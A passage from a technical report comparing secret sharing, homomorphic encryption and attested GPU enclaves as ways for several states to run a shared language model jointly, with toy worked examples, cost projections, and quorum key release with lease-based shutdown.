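Since x is 4 + a and y is 2 + b, the product is 4 × 2 + 4b + 2a + c, or 8 + 20 + 4 + 10 = 42. Both machines have the 4 and the 2 and hold shares of a, b and c, so each can compute its share of the product on its own. Machine A also adds the 8 to its share.

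Publishing the 4 reveals nothing about the weight, because a could be any number from 0 to 99. But the machines must not hide two weights with the same a. If they hid a second weight, 9, with the same a, they would publish 7, and anyone could see that the second weight was larger by 3. The weights of a finished model do not change, so the machines can publish each masked weight once and reuse it. Inputs change with every token and need fresh masks, but there are far fewer inputs than weights.

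The dealer of the triples could learn the weights. It knows that a is 2, so it can work out the weight if it also sees the published 4. A supplier that trained the model already knows the weights, so it could be the dealer, but it could read the members' prompts in the same way. The machines can also create the triples among themselves with a setup protocol, as *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains.

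*PUMA* (Dong, Lu et al., 2023) avoids ordinary triples by using three machines. It splits each secret into three additive shares and gives each machine a different pair. For any share of the weight and any share of the input, at least one machine holds both and can multiply them. Each machine adds up its part of the product, masks it and sends one number to a neighbour.

Any two of PUMA's three machines together hold all three shares and could reconstruct the whole model, but running it takes all three machines. For a group of states, this is a 2-of-3 scheme in which any one member can stop the model from running. Each share of a weight is 8 bytes and each machine stores two, so a weight that normally takes 2 bytes takes 16 on each machine. Mistral Large 4 would fill 16.8 terabytes of memory per machine.

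### The expensive steps

A language model alternates matrix multiplications, which consist of many multiplications and additions, with other functions that are harder to compute on shares. One of these is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The machines have to compute softmax using additions, multiplications and comparisons.

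PUMA subtracts the largest score from all the others, so that none is above zero. It treats any score below −14 as contributing nothing. For the rest, it approximates the exponential by dividing the score by 32, adding 1 and squaring the result five times. A score of −1 gives 0.362, where the exact value is 0.368. The machines have to exchange messages for each squaring, and they must finish one before starting the next.

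Comparisons take more work because a share does not show whether the secret is large or small. If machine A holds 81, the secret is 6 when machine B holds 25, but 99 when machine B holds 18. To compare two secrets, the machines have to work on the secrets' individual bits. Finding the largest score in a list takes many such comparisons.

One run of the small language model GPT-2 applies GeLU, a smooth non-linear activation function, about 3.9 million times, according to *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Matrix multiplication takes most of the time in ordinary inference, but non-linear functions usually take most of it in cryptographic inference.

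The approximations have little effect on the results. Dong and colleagues found that the accuracy of several small models changed by at most 0.011 on standard language tests. In their example, LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, produced the same tokens on secret shares as the unprotected model did. But with a prompt of only eight tokens, the model running on shares took 200 seconds to produce one token and 365 seconds to produce two.

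### Moving the work into preparation

Function secret sharing cuts down the messages by having a dealer prepare shares of a function before anybody asks a question. Suppose the machines need to know whether a secret x between 0 and 4 is at least 3. The dealer chooses a secret offset, here 2, and the machines see only x + 2 modulo 5. The dealer lists the right answers (1 for yes and 0 for no) in this shifted order and splits each into two shares modulo 10:

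| Position the machines see | Secret x | Answer | Machine A's table | Machine B's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

If x is 4, both machines look at position 1. Machine A reads 2 and machine B reads 9, which add up to 1 modulo 10. Neither machine can determine x, because it does not have the offset, and neither can determine the answer, because it has only its own table.

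A full table for a 50-bit number would have more than a quadrillion rows. Real systems therefore compress tables into short keys and rearrange the calculation to use smaller ones. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) uses a table of only 256 entries for GeLU. Its system, which uses two machines with graphics processors (GPUs) and a trusted dealer, ran Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters in 23 seconds and the 13-billion version in 38 seconds.

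Those times leave out the dealer's work. The machines can use each key only once, because hiding two numbers with the same offset would reveal the difference between them. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) count 255 gigabytes of keys per run for the smaller Llama model and 419 for the larger. The dealer also knows every offset, so the dealer and one machine could together uncover everything the offsets hide. A group of states would therefore have to choose a dealer that no member could bribe or break into.

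### Messages between distant capitals

PUMA's three machines could exchange messages in 0.1 milliseconds, as computers in one data centre can. A message from Washington to Tokyo and its reply take at least 109 milliseconds, because the cities are about 10,900 kilometres apart and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Better cables could not shorten this by much.

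The delay matters because many steps must run in sequence. For example, a model with 80 layers, each needing 50 sequential rounds of messages, would need 4,000 rounds per token. At 0.1 milliseconds per round, these would add 0.4 seconds to each token. Between Washington and Tokyo, they would add more than seven minutes, and a 500-token answer would take two and a half days from the delay alone. By comparison, splitting a model's layers among seven states took only seven handovers per token. In both cases, the delay would mainly slow each answer, not reduce total output.

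Das and colleagues project that running a 70-billion-parameter model on secret shares would require sending 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, depending on the system. That would take 24 to 77 minutes on a 100-megabit-per-second link.

The states could put all their machines in one building and give each member a locked room. This would nearly eliminate the delay and make fast links cheap, but the host country could force open every room, so the group would be relying on guards and diplomacy to keep the shares apart.

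### Systems in which one party already has the weights

BumbleBee, like most private inference systems, is built for a company and its customers. The protocol hides the company's model from the customer and the customer's input from the company. It uses homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret sharing for the remaining steps. BumbleBee takes about eight minutes per token for LLaMA-7B.

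If two states used BumbleBee as designed, one of them would possess the weights and could run the model without the other. The method can also multiply two matrices that are both secret-shared, so a group could probably adapt it to shared weights. The published speed does not include the extra encrypted computation this would require for every weight matrix.

Sigma is also designed for a model provider and a client. It masks the weights before the calculation begins, so an outside supplier could send the masked weights to two states. Neither state could read them alone, but either could with the dealer's help.

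Das and colleagues examined 62 systems for private inference and counted 49 that protect both the input and the model. Fewer would suit a group of states, because the 49 can include systems that hide the weights only from the customer.

### Machines that break the rules

PUMA, Sigma and BumbleBee all assume that whoever corrupts a machine still follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what the machine sees. A state could instead program its machine to send false messages. In the multiplication example, suppose machine A publishes 28 instead of 27 for its part of y − b. The machines then use 3 instead of 2 for y − b and get 48 instead of 42. Anyone who knew both answers could subtract them and get 6, the secret weight.

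An error in a real model would pass through many later steps, so the attack would seldom be this easy, but a protocol that assumes every machine follows the rules offers no guarantee against it. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 make this assumption, four tolerate cheating, and three are unclear. States that divide a model's weights because they distrust each other have good reason to want protection against cheating.

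Protecting against machines that cheat may not be much slower than assuming they follow the rules. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) developed Mosformer, a three-machine system that tolerates cheating, and report speeds comparable to or better than those of several systems that assume the machines follow the rules, including BumbleBee. But they tested it on BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, and their claim covers only the online phase, after the machines have finished their preparation.

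### One comparable pair in 1,891

The times reported for Sigma and PUMA differ by a factor of about seven, but they aren't directly comparable. Sigma ran a 7-billion-parameter model in 23 seconds on GPUs, but it relied on a dealer and that time excludes the preparation. PUMA took 164 seconds for its second token on ordinary processors, and that time includes all the work.

Das and colleagues set out to measure how widespread this problem is. For each of the 62 systems, they recorded what it protects, from whom, on which model, how exactly it reproduces the original calculations, which costs it includes and on what network. They then put every possible pair of systems, 1,891 in all, through eight tests of whether the two had made the same assumptions. A pair had to pass all eight to count as directly comparable:

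| Conditions applied so far | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same type of workload | 395 |
| Same faithfulness to the original model | 277 |
| Same attackers, protected assets and cost accounting as well | 58 |
| All eight tests | 1 |

The remaining pair is two homomorphic systems, which match because the developers of one rebuilt the other. Even these developers disagree about whether the total time should include the user's preparation.

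The researchers assigned the labels by hand, so some are debatable. A language model that independently extracted the same facts from the papers agreed with them 70% of the time, although many of the mismatches arose because it did not infer details that a paper left unstated. The main result is more robust than that figure suggests, because even if every missing detail had matched, only 93 pairs would have been comparable. A government choosing between these systems would have to test them itself rather than rely on their published speeds.

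The largest model that anyone had run with full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 (PUMA) and 13 billion in 2024 (Sigma). The record was still 13 billion in July 2026, when Das and colleagues finished collecting papers. Mistral Large 4 is about 80 times that size. These figures exclude two larger models. FLUTE handled a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypted only part of it, and CryptoMoE handled a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters, of which about 2.8 billion are active per token.

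### What a 500-token answer would take

Nobody has run a 405-billion-parameter model this way, so Das and colleagues estimated the cost from smaller models using a power law, in which cost grows as the number of parameters raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of parameters doubles the cost.

For Sigma they had measurements at several sizes, from 0.124 to 13 billion parameters, and could fit the exponent. Their figures imply roughly 0.7 for time, so a model twice as large would take about 1.6 times as long. For PUMA and BumbleBee they started from one large model and assumed an exponent of 1 for time. PUMA's estimate is therefore 164 seconds × 405 / 7, or about 2.6 hours per token. The last column below multiplies their figure for one token by 500:

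| | Measured, 7–13 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion | 500 tokens at 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, time per token | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours | 54 days |
| BumbleBee, time per token | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours | 9 months |
| Sigma, time per token | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds | 53 hours |
| Sigma, keys per token | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB | 2,450 TB |

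Sigma's 53 hours do not include the time to deliver the keys. Delivering them over a 10-gigabit line would take 65 minutes per token, or about 23 days for the whole 500-token answer. Since the keys do not depend on the question, the dealer could prepare them months ahead and send them on drives, but each answer would use up the keys on more than 120 drives of 20 terabytes each.

At 384 seconds per token, a pair of machines running Sigma produces 225 tokens a day. The agency of 1,000 people in the earlier example used 40 million tokens a day, which would require roughly 180,000 pairs. One server with eight chips could supply the same number of tokens from unprotected weights.

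These figures could be too high or too low. Das and colleagues tested the method by fitting a curve to Sigma's three smaller models and using it to predict the results for the 13-billion-parameter one. The predictions were within 7.7% for time and 5.3% for keys. But 405 billion parameters is 31 times the largest size anyone measured. Between 7 and 13 billion parameters, Sigma's time grew faster than the fitted curve, with an exponent of about 0.8. That exponent would give about ten minutes per token at 405 billion parameters instead of six, and an exponent of 1 would give 20 minutes.

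Das and colleagues' estimate for BumbleBee may be too high. They started from 832 seconds, close to the 14 minutes in an earlier version of the BumbleBee paper, but the published version gives about eight minutes. Starting from eight minutes, the estimate for a model with 405 billion parameters falls from 13 hours per token to under eight hours.

PUMA's estimate is probably too low for real use because it leaves out the time to process the prompt. Doubling the prompt from four tokens to eight raised PUMA's time to generate the first token from 122 to 200 seconds, and an ordinary request can contain thousands of tokens.

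None of these corrections would make the systems practical. Das and colleagues put the gap between private and ordinary inference at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 for a model with 70 billion parameters. Their projections for purely homomorphic encryption fall in the same range.

### What could narrow the gap

Faster links would speed up some systems much more than others. PUMA sends 2.1 gigabytes per token, which takes under a second at the 20 gigabits per second that Das and colleagues list for it, so the other 163 seconds must go almost entirely into calculation. Sigma sends 19 gigabytes per run for the 13-billion-parameter model, which would take about 16 of its 38 seconds at 9.4 gigabits per second. Eliminating that network time would not quite double Sigma's speed.

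GPUs would help PUMA more, since it ran on ordinary processors. *CRYPTGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) ran a three-machine protocol on GPUs, which made one type of matrix calculation more than 150 times as fast but a simple non-linear function only about ten times as fast. A system that originally spent half its time on each would run about 19 times as fast. Sigma already uses GPUs, and keeping them busy required smaller keys and messages.

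A mixture-of-experts model needs less computation if the machines can skip the inactive experts. At PUMA's speed, Mistral Large 4 would take about 20 minutes per token with only its active parameters and nearly seven hours with all of them. But the choice of experts depends on the prompt, so revealing it to the machines leaks information about the prompt. The system can hide the choice by giving every expert the same amount of work. Each token uses four of the 128 experts, so 32 tokens from different users could use each expert once on average. Some experts are chosen more often than others, however, so the system would have to do extra work or send some tokens to a less suitable expert.

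Another method is to produce several tokens per run. In speculative decoding, a small public model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) applies this to private inference between two parties. If each run produced three tokens on average, a 500-token answer would need about 167 runs instead of 500.

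Combining these gains gives an optimistic estimate. At PUMA's speed, Mistral Large 4 would take 20 minutes per token. If GPUs made it 19 times as fast, and checking three drafted tokens took no longer than producing one, a token would take about 21 seconds and a 500-token answer about three hours. Governments might accept that for an occasional question they wanted to ask jointly. But many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about two and a half days.

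Larger savings require changes to the model or to the protection. A supplier that planned to share its model this way could train it from the start with functions that are efficient to compute on shares, although simpler functions can make the model less capable. The group could also leave most of the layers readable and secret-share only a few. This would save a lot, but the protection would be closer to that of splitting the layers, since members could try to retrain the hidden part.

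Some systems shuffle the intermediate numbers instead of fully hiding them. *PermLLM* (2024) claims private inference within three seconds over long-distance connections, far faster than the systems above. But Das and colleagues report that attackers have since recovered weights, which a supplier most wants to protect, from systems that rely on shuffling.

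## Computing on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) avoids the constant messages that slow down secret-shared inference. A single machine does the whole calculation on encrypted numbers, and the key holders decrypt only the answer. But almost all published systems use FHE to hide the user's prompt and leave the weights readable on the machine that runs the model, whereas a group of states sharing a model needs to hide the weights.

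### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Most FHE systems for language models use the CKKS scheme, which encrypts a number by adding a random-looking multiple of the secret key and a little noise. In a toy version, the secret key is 13, all arithmetic keeps only the last six digits, and the scheme stores each number as 100 times its value.

To encrypt the input 7 with the key 13, the user multiplies 7 by 100 and adds a noise of 2, which gives 702. The rest of the arithmetic is modulo 1,000,000. She picks a random number, 654,321, multiplies it by the key to get 506,173, and subtracts this from 702 to get 494,529. The ciphertext is the pair (654,321; 494,529). Anyone with the key can multiply the first number by 13 and add the second to get 702, then divide by 100 to get 7.02. Without the noise, somebody who knew the message behind a ciphertext could solve for the key. Real ciphertexts are pairs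 of polynomials, usually with 65,536 coefficients each, so nobody can find the key by trying every possibility.

A machine adds two encrypted numbers by adding their pairs. To multiply the input by a readable weight of 6, stored as 600, it multiplies both halves of the input's pair by 600 and gets (592,600; 717,400), which decrypts to 421,200. The input and the weight were both stored at 100 times their value, so the answer is 421,200 / 10,000, or 42.12. The correct answer is 42, so the error has grown from 0.02 to 0.12.

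The machine then divides both halves by 100 to remove the extra factor, which leaves (5,926; 7,174). The result still decrypts to 42.12, but the arithmetic now keeps only four digits instead of six. A second multiplication by 600 would produce about 2.5 million, which does not fit in four digits, so the toy scheme allows only one multiplication. Real settings start with far more digits, often enough for several dozen multiplications in a row, and each multiplication uses up some of them.

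Bootstrapping restores the lost digits. The machine runs a version of the decryption on the ciphertext, using an encrypted copy of the key. The result is a fresh encryption of the same number, which is never exposed. This is slow and adds some error, so designers try to bootstrap as rarely as possible.

### Fitting a language model into the scheme

With the usual settings, a CKKS ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers in a row of slots, and each operation acts on all the slots at once. This suits steps that treat every number alike, but multiplying by a matrix requires combining numbers from different slots.

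The machine does this by rotating the row. To multiply the matrix [1 2 / 3 4] by the input (5, 6), it first multiplies the input by the diagonal, (1, 4), to get (5, 24). It then rotates the input to (6, 5) and multiplies that by the remaining entries, (2, 3), to get (12, 15). Adding the two results gives (17, 39), the correct product. Each rotation changes the key under which the data are encrypted. Changing it back, a step called key switching, takes much longer than an addition, so a system's speed depends heavily on how its designers arrange the numbers in the slots.

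The non-linear steps need substitutes, because CKKS can only add, multiply and rotate. Softmax, for example, involves exponentials and a division. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Themis, a system that handles softmax by repeated doubling. Suppose the scores are 0 and −2. Themis first halves them to 0 and −1, where a short polynomial approximates the exponential well, and gets the fractions 0.731 and 0.269. It then squares these and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.881 and 0.119, the correct fractions for the original scores. Most layers of the model need two doublings and the last needs five, with extra bootstrapping for the longer sequences.

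Both the rescaling and the normalisation steps that keep a layer's numbers at a steady size require computing one over a square root. A polynomial can approximate this function too, but only over a limited range. Fan and colleagues recorded the range of values on sample text and widened it by a factor of 1.2. An unusual prompt could still push a value outside the widened range, where the polynomial may be badly wrong.

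Replacing the exact functions with polynomials reduces accuracy only slightly on ordinary text. When Fan and colleagues tested this on only about 1,000 tokens, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 12.67 to 12.79. They have not yet reported the same test under full encryption, but in three encrypted runs on one prompt, the model produced the expected next token each time.

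### Hidden prompts and readable weights

Themis runs Llama-3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, for a client who does not trust the server. The client encrypts the prompt and keeps the only key. The server holds the weights unencrypted, computes on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted answer. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and do not try to protect them.

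Some systems are designed to protect the weights, but only from the client. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine FHE with secret sharing in *FESC* to offer what they call two-sided privacy, in which the client learns nothing about the model beyond its answer. The server still has the weights, as it does with BumbleBee.

These systems are nevertheless the best evidence of how fast FHE can run a language model. They have improved quickly this year, and the table gives the time to process a 128-token prompt on Llama-3-8B and produce the first token of the answer:

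| System | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline in the style of THOR | One H100 | 1,651.9 seconds |
| Themis | One H100 | 366.4 seconds |
| TurboFHE | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds |

THOR is a 2025 system for BERT, a much smaller model than Llama. Fan and colleagues adapted its arrangement of the slots to Llama and found that the server spent most of its matrix time repeatedly converting weights into polynomial form. Themis reuses each converted piece for several ciphertexts. The comparison is fair because both sides used the same model, prompt, encryption settings and chip.

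TurboFHE (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that automatically works out how to divide an FHE calculation among several GPUs. For Llama, the researchers rebuilt the method of another system, Sylph, whose designers had reported 20 seconds with a specialised multi-GPU version. The gap between Themis and TurboFHE therefore reflects different algorithms and settings as well as better use of the chip. Eight GPUs were less than four times as fast as one because some steps have to wait for others and the GPUs have to exchange large ciphertexts.

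For larger models, Das and colleagues projected the cost of NEXUS, an FHE system that processes 32 prompts together on four A100 GPUs. The published figure of 52 seconds per token divides the time for the whole batch by 32:

| Time per token | About 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over 32 prompts | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes |
| For one prompt alone | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

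Batching makes better use of the slots, but each of the 32 users still waits for the whole batch. At 405 billion parameters, a 500-token answer would take about 16 months for either one user or a batch of 32.

TurboFHE suggests that these projections are already too pessimistic. Its time of 25.3 seconds on eight H100s, scaled in proportion to parameter count, comes to about 21 minutes for a 405-billion-parameter model. Later tokens might take less time than the first if the server can reuse encrypted results from earlier tokens, a method several groups began to develop this year. But all these figures assume that the server can read the weights.

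### Encrypting the weights as well

Hiding the weights changes the basic multiplication. Suppose the supplier encrypts the weight 6 in the toy scheme, with a noise of 1, as the pair (123,456; 395,673). The machine now has to multiply two pairs, and the result has three parts instead of two. To decrypt it, the key-holder multiplies the second part by the key and the third by the key squared, which is 169:

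| | Readable weight | Encrypted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Part that needs no key | 717,400 | 773,017 |
| Part to multiply by 13 | 592,600 | 725,257 |
| Part to multiply by 169 | none | 853,376 |
| Decrypted total | 421,200 | 421,902 |
| Answer | 42.12 | 42.19 |

Multiplying the result again would add more parts, so the machine first has to fold the third part back into the other two. This step, called relinearisation, is another key switch. *FHECore* (Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two operations side by side, and only the multiplication of two ciphertexts includes a key switch. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes the extra computation as substantial.

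Leaving the prompt unencrypted would hardly help, because only the first layer could multiply encrypted weights by unencrypted numbers. That layer's output depends on the weights, so it must stay encrypted, and every later layer would multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts.

Memory is the other difficulty. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Long-Sequence Homomorphic Encrypted Transformer Inference via Hybrid Parallelism on Multi-GPU Systems* that converting a 16-bit weight into the polynomial form that CKKS needs makes it about 110 times as large. Encrypting it doubles that, because a ciphertext has two polynomials. Llama-3-8B would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 3.5 terabytes, and Mistral Large 4 from 2.1 terabytes to about 460 terabytes. Fewer digits would make the ciphertexts smaller, but the machine would have to bootstrap more often.

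Some arrangements also store the same weight several times so that it lines up with different slots, which takes more space. Gong and colleagues report that the converted weights of BERT, run on a 2,048-token input, take up more than 700 gigabytes. A server with readable weights can store them in compact form and convert them as needed, but a server with encrypted weights has to store the large ciphertexts and move them to the chips for every pass.

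No published system appears to have run a whole language model on encrypted weights. The nearest recent measurement is from fine-tuning. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) encrypted a small set of added weights and left the main weights unencrypted. Processing 16 texts on a two-layer model took 650 seconds.

The timings for Themis allow a rough estimate of how much slower computing on encrypted weights would be. Attention, which compares tokens with one another, already multiplies ciphertexts by ciphertexts. For a 128-token prompt, its two matrix products take 0.8 seconds per layer. The weight matrices in the same layer involve about 208 times as many individual multiplications, so at the same rate they would take about 166 seconds, instead of 5 seconds with readable weights. A pass through all 32 layers would then take about an hour and a half, 15 times as long as now.

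That estimate may be too high, because much of the time in attention goes into rotating ciphertexts into position, and the supplier could encrypt the weights in an arrangement that needs fewer rotations. But the estimate also leaves out the time to move terabytes of ciphertext to the chip, which would raise it. If the factor of 15 held for larger models, the 21 minutes per token for a 405-billion-parameter model would become about five hours.

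A mixture-of-experts model loses most of its advantage unless the key-holders reveal which experts it chose, because the server would otherwise have to run all of them.

### A quorum that decrypts only answers

Threshold FHE combines this kind of calculation with the joint public key and partial decryption described earlier. The supplier encrypts the weights and the user encrypts the prompt, both under the public key. A server does the calculation, and a quorum then decrypts the answer.

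The toy answer, (5,926; 7,174), shows how two members could do this. The arithmetic keeps only the last four digits, and the members hold shares of 4,271 and 5,742, which add up to 10,013, so the key is 13. Each member multiplies 5,926 by her own share, which gives 9,946 and 7,092. Adding both results to 7,174 gives 4,212, or 42.12, without anyone assembling the key. In practice each member also adds noise to her result, since the others could otherwise work out her share. The recipient should get a rounded answer, because the exact error in a CKKS result contains information about the key. Shamir's method extends the scheme to quorums such as 5-of-7.

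For a group of states, this has two advantages over secret-shared inference. First, the members need to exchange messages only when they decrypt, so a token would require one round of messages between distant capitals instead of thousands. A ciphertext ready for decryption can be as small as a megabyte. Second, the server needs no secrets, so any member could run it, and another could take over if the first failed or withdrew.

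The weakness is that the weights and the answers are encrypted under the same key, so a quorum that can decrypt an answer can secretly decrypt the weights in the same way. They need the same key because the machine can only multiply a weight by a prompt if both use it.

A quorum could also give away the weights unknowingly. Every ciphertext looks random, so members cannot distinguish an encrypted answer from a batch of encrypted weights. A dishonest server could send them weights in place of answers and collect the decrypted weights. To prevent this, the members would have to check where each ciphertext came from. For example, a second member could repeat the calculation and check that the two ciphertexts are identical, but this doubles the computation.

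Limiting the number of decryptions takes less computation. If each ciphertext held 32,768 weights, a server would need about 32 million decryptions to extract Mistral Large 4. If members allowed one per minute, this would take 61 years. The limit works because FHE is so slow, and a system fast enough for everyday use would need a much higher limit. Members could also refuse to decrypt more than one token at a time, but the server would then have to choose the token while the scores were encrypted. That takes many comparisons, which CKKS performs slowly.

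### What faster chips could change

Today's AI chips are poorly suited to FHE. They are built to multiply many short numbers, of 4 to 16 bits, while FHE needs modular arithmetic on 32-bit or 64-bit integers. Programmers can split the long numbers into short pieces, but according to Daksha and colleagues, splitting and reassembling them takes nearly 40% of the time in the most important FHE operation.

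Their own proposal, FHECore, would add a small unit for this arithmetic to an ordinary GPU. They estimate that it would make complete FHE programs 2.12 times as fast and enlarge an A100 by 2.4%. These figures come from replaying recorded instructions on a software model of the chip and from a computer-generated layout. Nobody has made the chip, and the largest language model tested was BERT-Tiny.

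Designers of FHE-only chips claim much larger gains. Many of the best-known designs, including BTS and ARK from 2022, also exist only as simulations. Daksha and colleagues point out that such a chip takes years and millions of dollars to develop, during which better algorithms may make it obsolete. A few working FHE chips exist, but all the Llama results above came from ordinary GPUs.

Buyers should also ask what baseline a claimed speedup uses. A chip that is a thousand times as fast as one ordinary processor core may not be much faster than a good GPU program. Software alone has also brought large gains. TurboFHE ran THOR's method for BERT on one A100 in 24.6 seconds, compared with the 602 seconds THOR's designers had reported. A chip designer who used the older figure as a baseline could claim a speedup of more than 20 times for hardware no better than an A100.

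FHE would have to become about 18,000 times as fast to cut the time per token from five hours to one second. Another gain like the one from THOR to TurboFHE, combined with FHECore's simulated speedup, would make it about 50 times as fast and bring the time down to about six minutes per token.

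## Running the model inside attested hardware

Attested hardware slows a model by a few percent instead of a few thousandfold, because the chips decrypt the weights and then compute with them normally. A boundary built into the chips is meant to keep the weights from the machine's operator. A group that relies on this boundary must trust the chipmakers far more than it would with secret sharing or homomorphic encryption.

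### What the chips keep from their operator

On an ordinary server, the operator can read the weights of any model running in a virtual machine, because the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, has access to all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, features of recent server processors, remove that access. The processor encrypts the memory of a chosen virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and it detects attempts to alter that memory. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine.

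Large language models run on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a confidential mode, in which the GPU blocks the host from its memory and talks to the confidential virtual machine over encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe what this mode encrypts on a server with eight B200 chips:

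- data passing between the main processor and a GPU, including the weights as they load
- the commands that start each calculation on a GPU
- traffic between the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection.

The weights begin as an encrypted file on the host's disk. The confidential virtual machine decrypts them inside its protected memory and encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival. They then stay in the GPU's memory while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid describe that memory as encrypted too. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that access rules, not encryption, protect it. The difference would matter if a host could physically reach the memory.

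### Checking a machine in another country

A state that sends its key share abroad needs to know that the receiving machine is in this mode and runs the agreed program. The hardware can provide evidence of both. Each GPU contains a secret signing key that the factory fuses into the silicon and that no software can read, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. At startup, the hardware computes and signs a short fingerprint, or hash, of the software it has loaded. Changing a single character of the program changes the whole fingerprint. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public certificates and compare the fingerprint, usually called a measurement, with the expected one.

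A matching fingerprint proves only that the program is the expected one, which could still have been written to hide pieces of the weights in its answers. The members therefore have to read the source code, and each has to confirm that this code produces the fingerprint. *Quorum deployments* explains that at Turnkey, a company that guards cryptocurrency keys in enclaves, operators confirm this by building the program themselves. This works only if the same source code always produces an identical file, and ordinary build tools often prevent that, for example by inserting the date.

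The check ultimately relies on the manufacturers, who sign to certify that the chips are genuine. According to *Google Cloud Expands Confidential Computing for AI Workloads Globally* (2026), Google's cloud customers can use a checking service run by Intel instead of trusting Google, but they must then trust Intel. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and a member that fears the US government might compel one of them to certify a false chip has no technical way to rule this out. Outsiders also cannot easily examine the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, mentions proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles.

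### Releasing the key to an enclave

With attestation in place, a quorum can open the weights for one particular program on one particular machine:

1. The host starts the agreed program in a confidential virtual machine with its GPUs in confidential mode. The program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the enclave.
2. Each member sends a random number. The hardware signs a report that contains this number, the program's fingerprint and the new public key. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
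3. Each member checks the signatures on the processor's report and the GPUs' reports, and compares the fingerprint with that of its own build.
4. A member that is satisfied encrypts its key share with the program's public key and sends it. The host passes the message on but cannot read it.
5. Once the program has a quorum of shares, it rebuilds the file key and decrypts the weights.

In the toy example from earlier, the members hold the shares 10, 2 and 5, any two of which give the secret, 7. The program picks the private key 4 and publishes 2⁴ = 16, modulo 23. Holder 1 encrypts her share with ElGamal, using the random number 3, and sends 2³ = 8 and 10 × 16³ = 20. Holder 2 uses the random number 5 and sends 9 and 12. The program computes the masks, 8⁴ = 2 and 9⁴ = 6, and divides by them to get the shares, 10 and 2. The height of the line at zero is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, or 7 modulo 11. The host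 has seen only 16, (8, 20) and (9, 12), and could learn nothing from them if the numbers were of realistic length.

The signed report has to include the public key. Otherwise the host could send the members its own public key and read every share.

Because the enclave rebuilds a key from the members' shares, the members should either split a separate key for each model or send the enclave partial decryptions of the file key instead, encrypted as the shares would have been.

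Parts of this are already in commercial use. Turnkey's enclaves receive their master secret by the same procedure, and Turnkey's *QuorumOS is now open source* reports that the system has been in production for over two years. Microsoft's *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) lets members who distrust one another govern a program running in enclaves, and an Azure service for tamper-proof records uses it. But Turnkey's operators work for a single company, and both systems protect small secrets and records on ordinary processors, not a large model on GPUs.

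The quorum can also use the fingerprint to enforce its policy. If the limits on each member's use are part of the program, the host cannot loosen them without changing the fingerprint, and the changed program would have to get the key from the members again.

### Leases and restarts

According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at startup. A program that has the key could therefore run for years, whatever the members decided later. To keep the power to stop it, the members have to approve a program with a lease, which erases the key and the weights at a deadline unless a quorum has sent signed renewals. Under a 5-of-7 rule with a 24-hour lease, three members who decline to renew stop the model within a day.

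Unlike with plaintext weights, the members have checked the deletion code, and no copy should exist outside the enclave. However, a host that broke into the chip, as researchers have done with several kinds of enclave, would still have the weights after the lease ended.

A short lease stops the model quickly but makes the service fragile. With a one-hour lease, a network failure that cut off three members for an hour would stop the service for everyone. Renewing early reduces this risk. If the members renew a 24-hour lease every hour, an outage has to last about 23 hours to stop the model.

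The program also needs to measure time without trusting the host, which could extend the lease by slowing the clock. It can use the processor's protected counter, if there is one, or count the tokens it generates. A lease for 43 million tokens, which the server in the earlier example generates in a day, expires after that many tokens regardless of the clock. A host that used the model sparingly could make that lease last for months, so a group would probably want both a time limit and a token limit.

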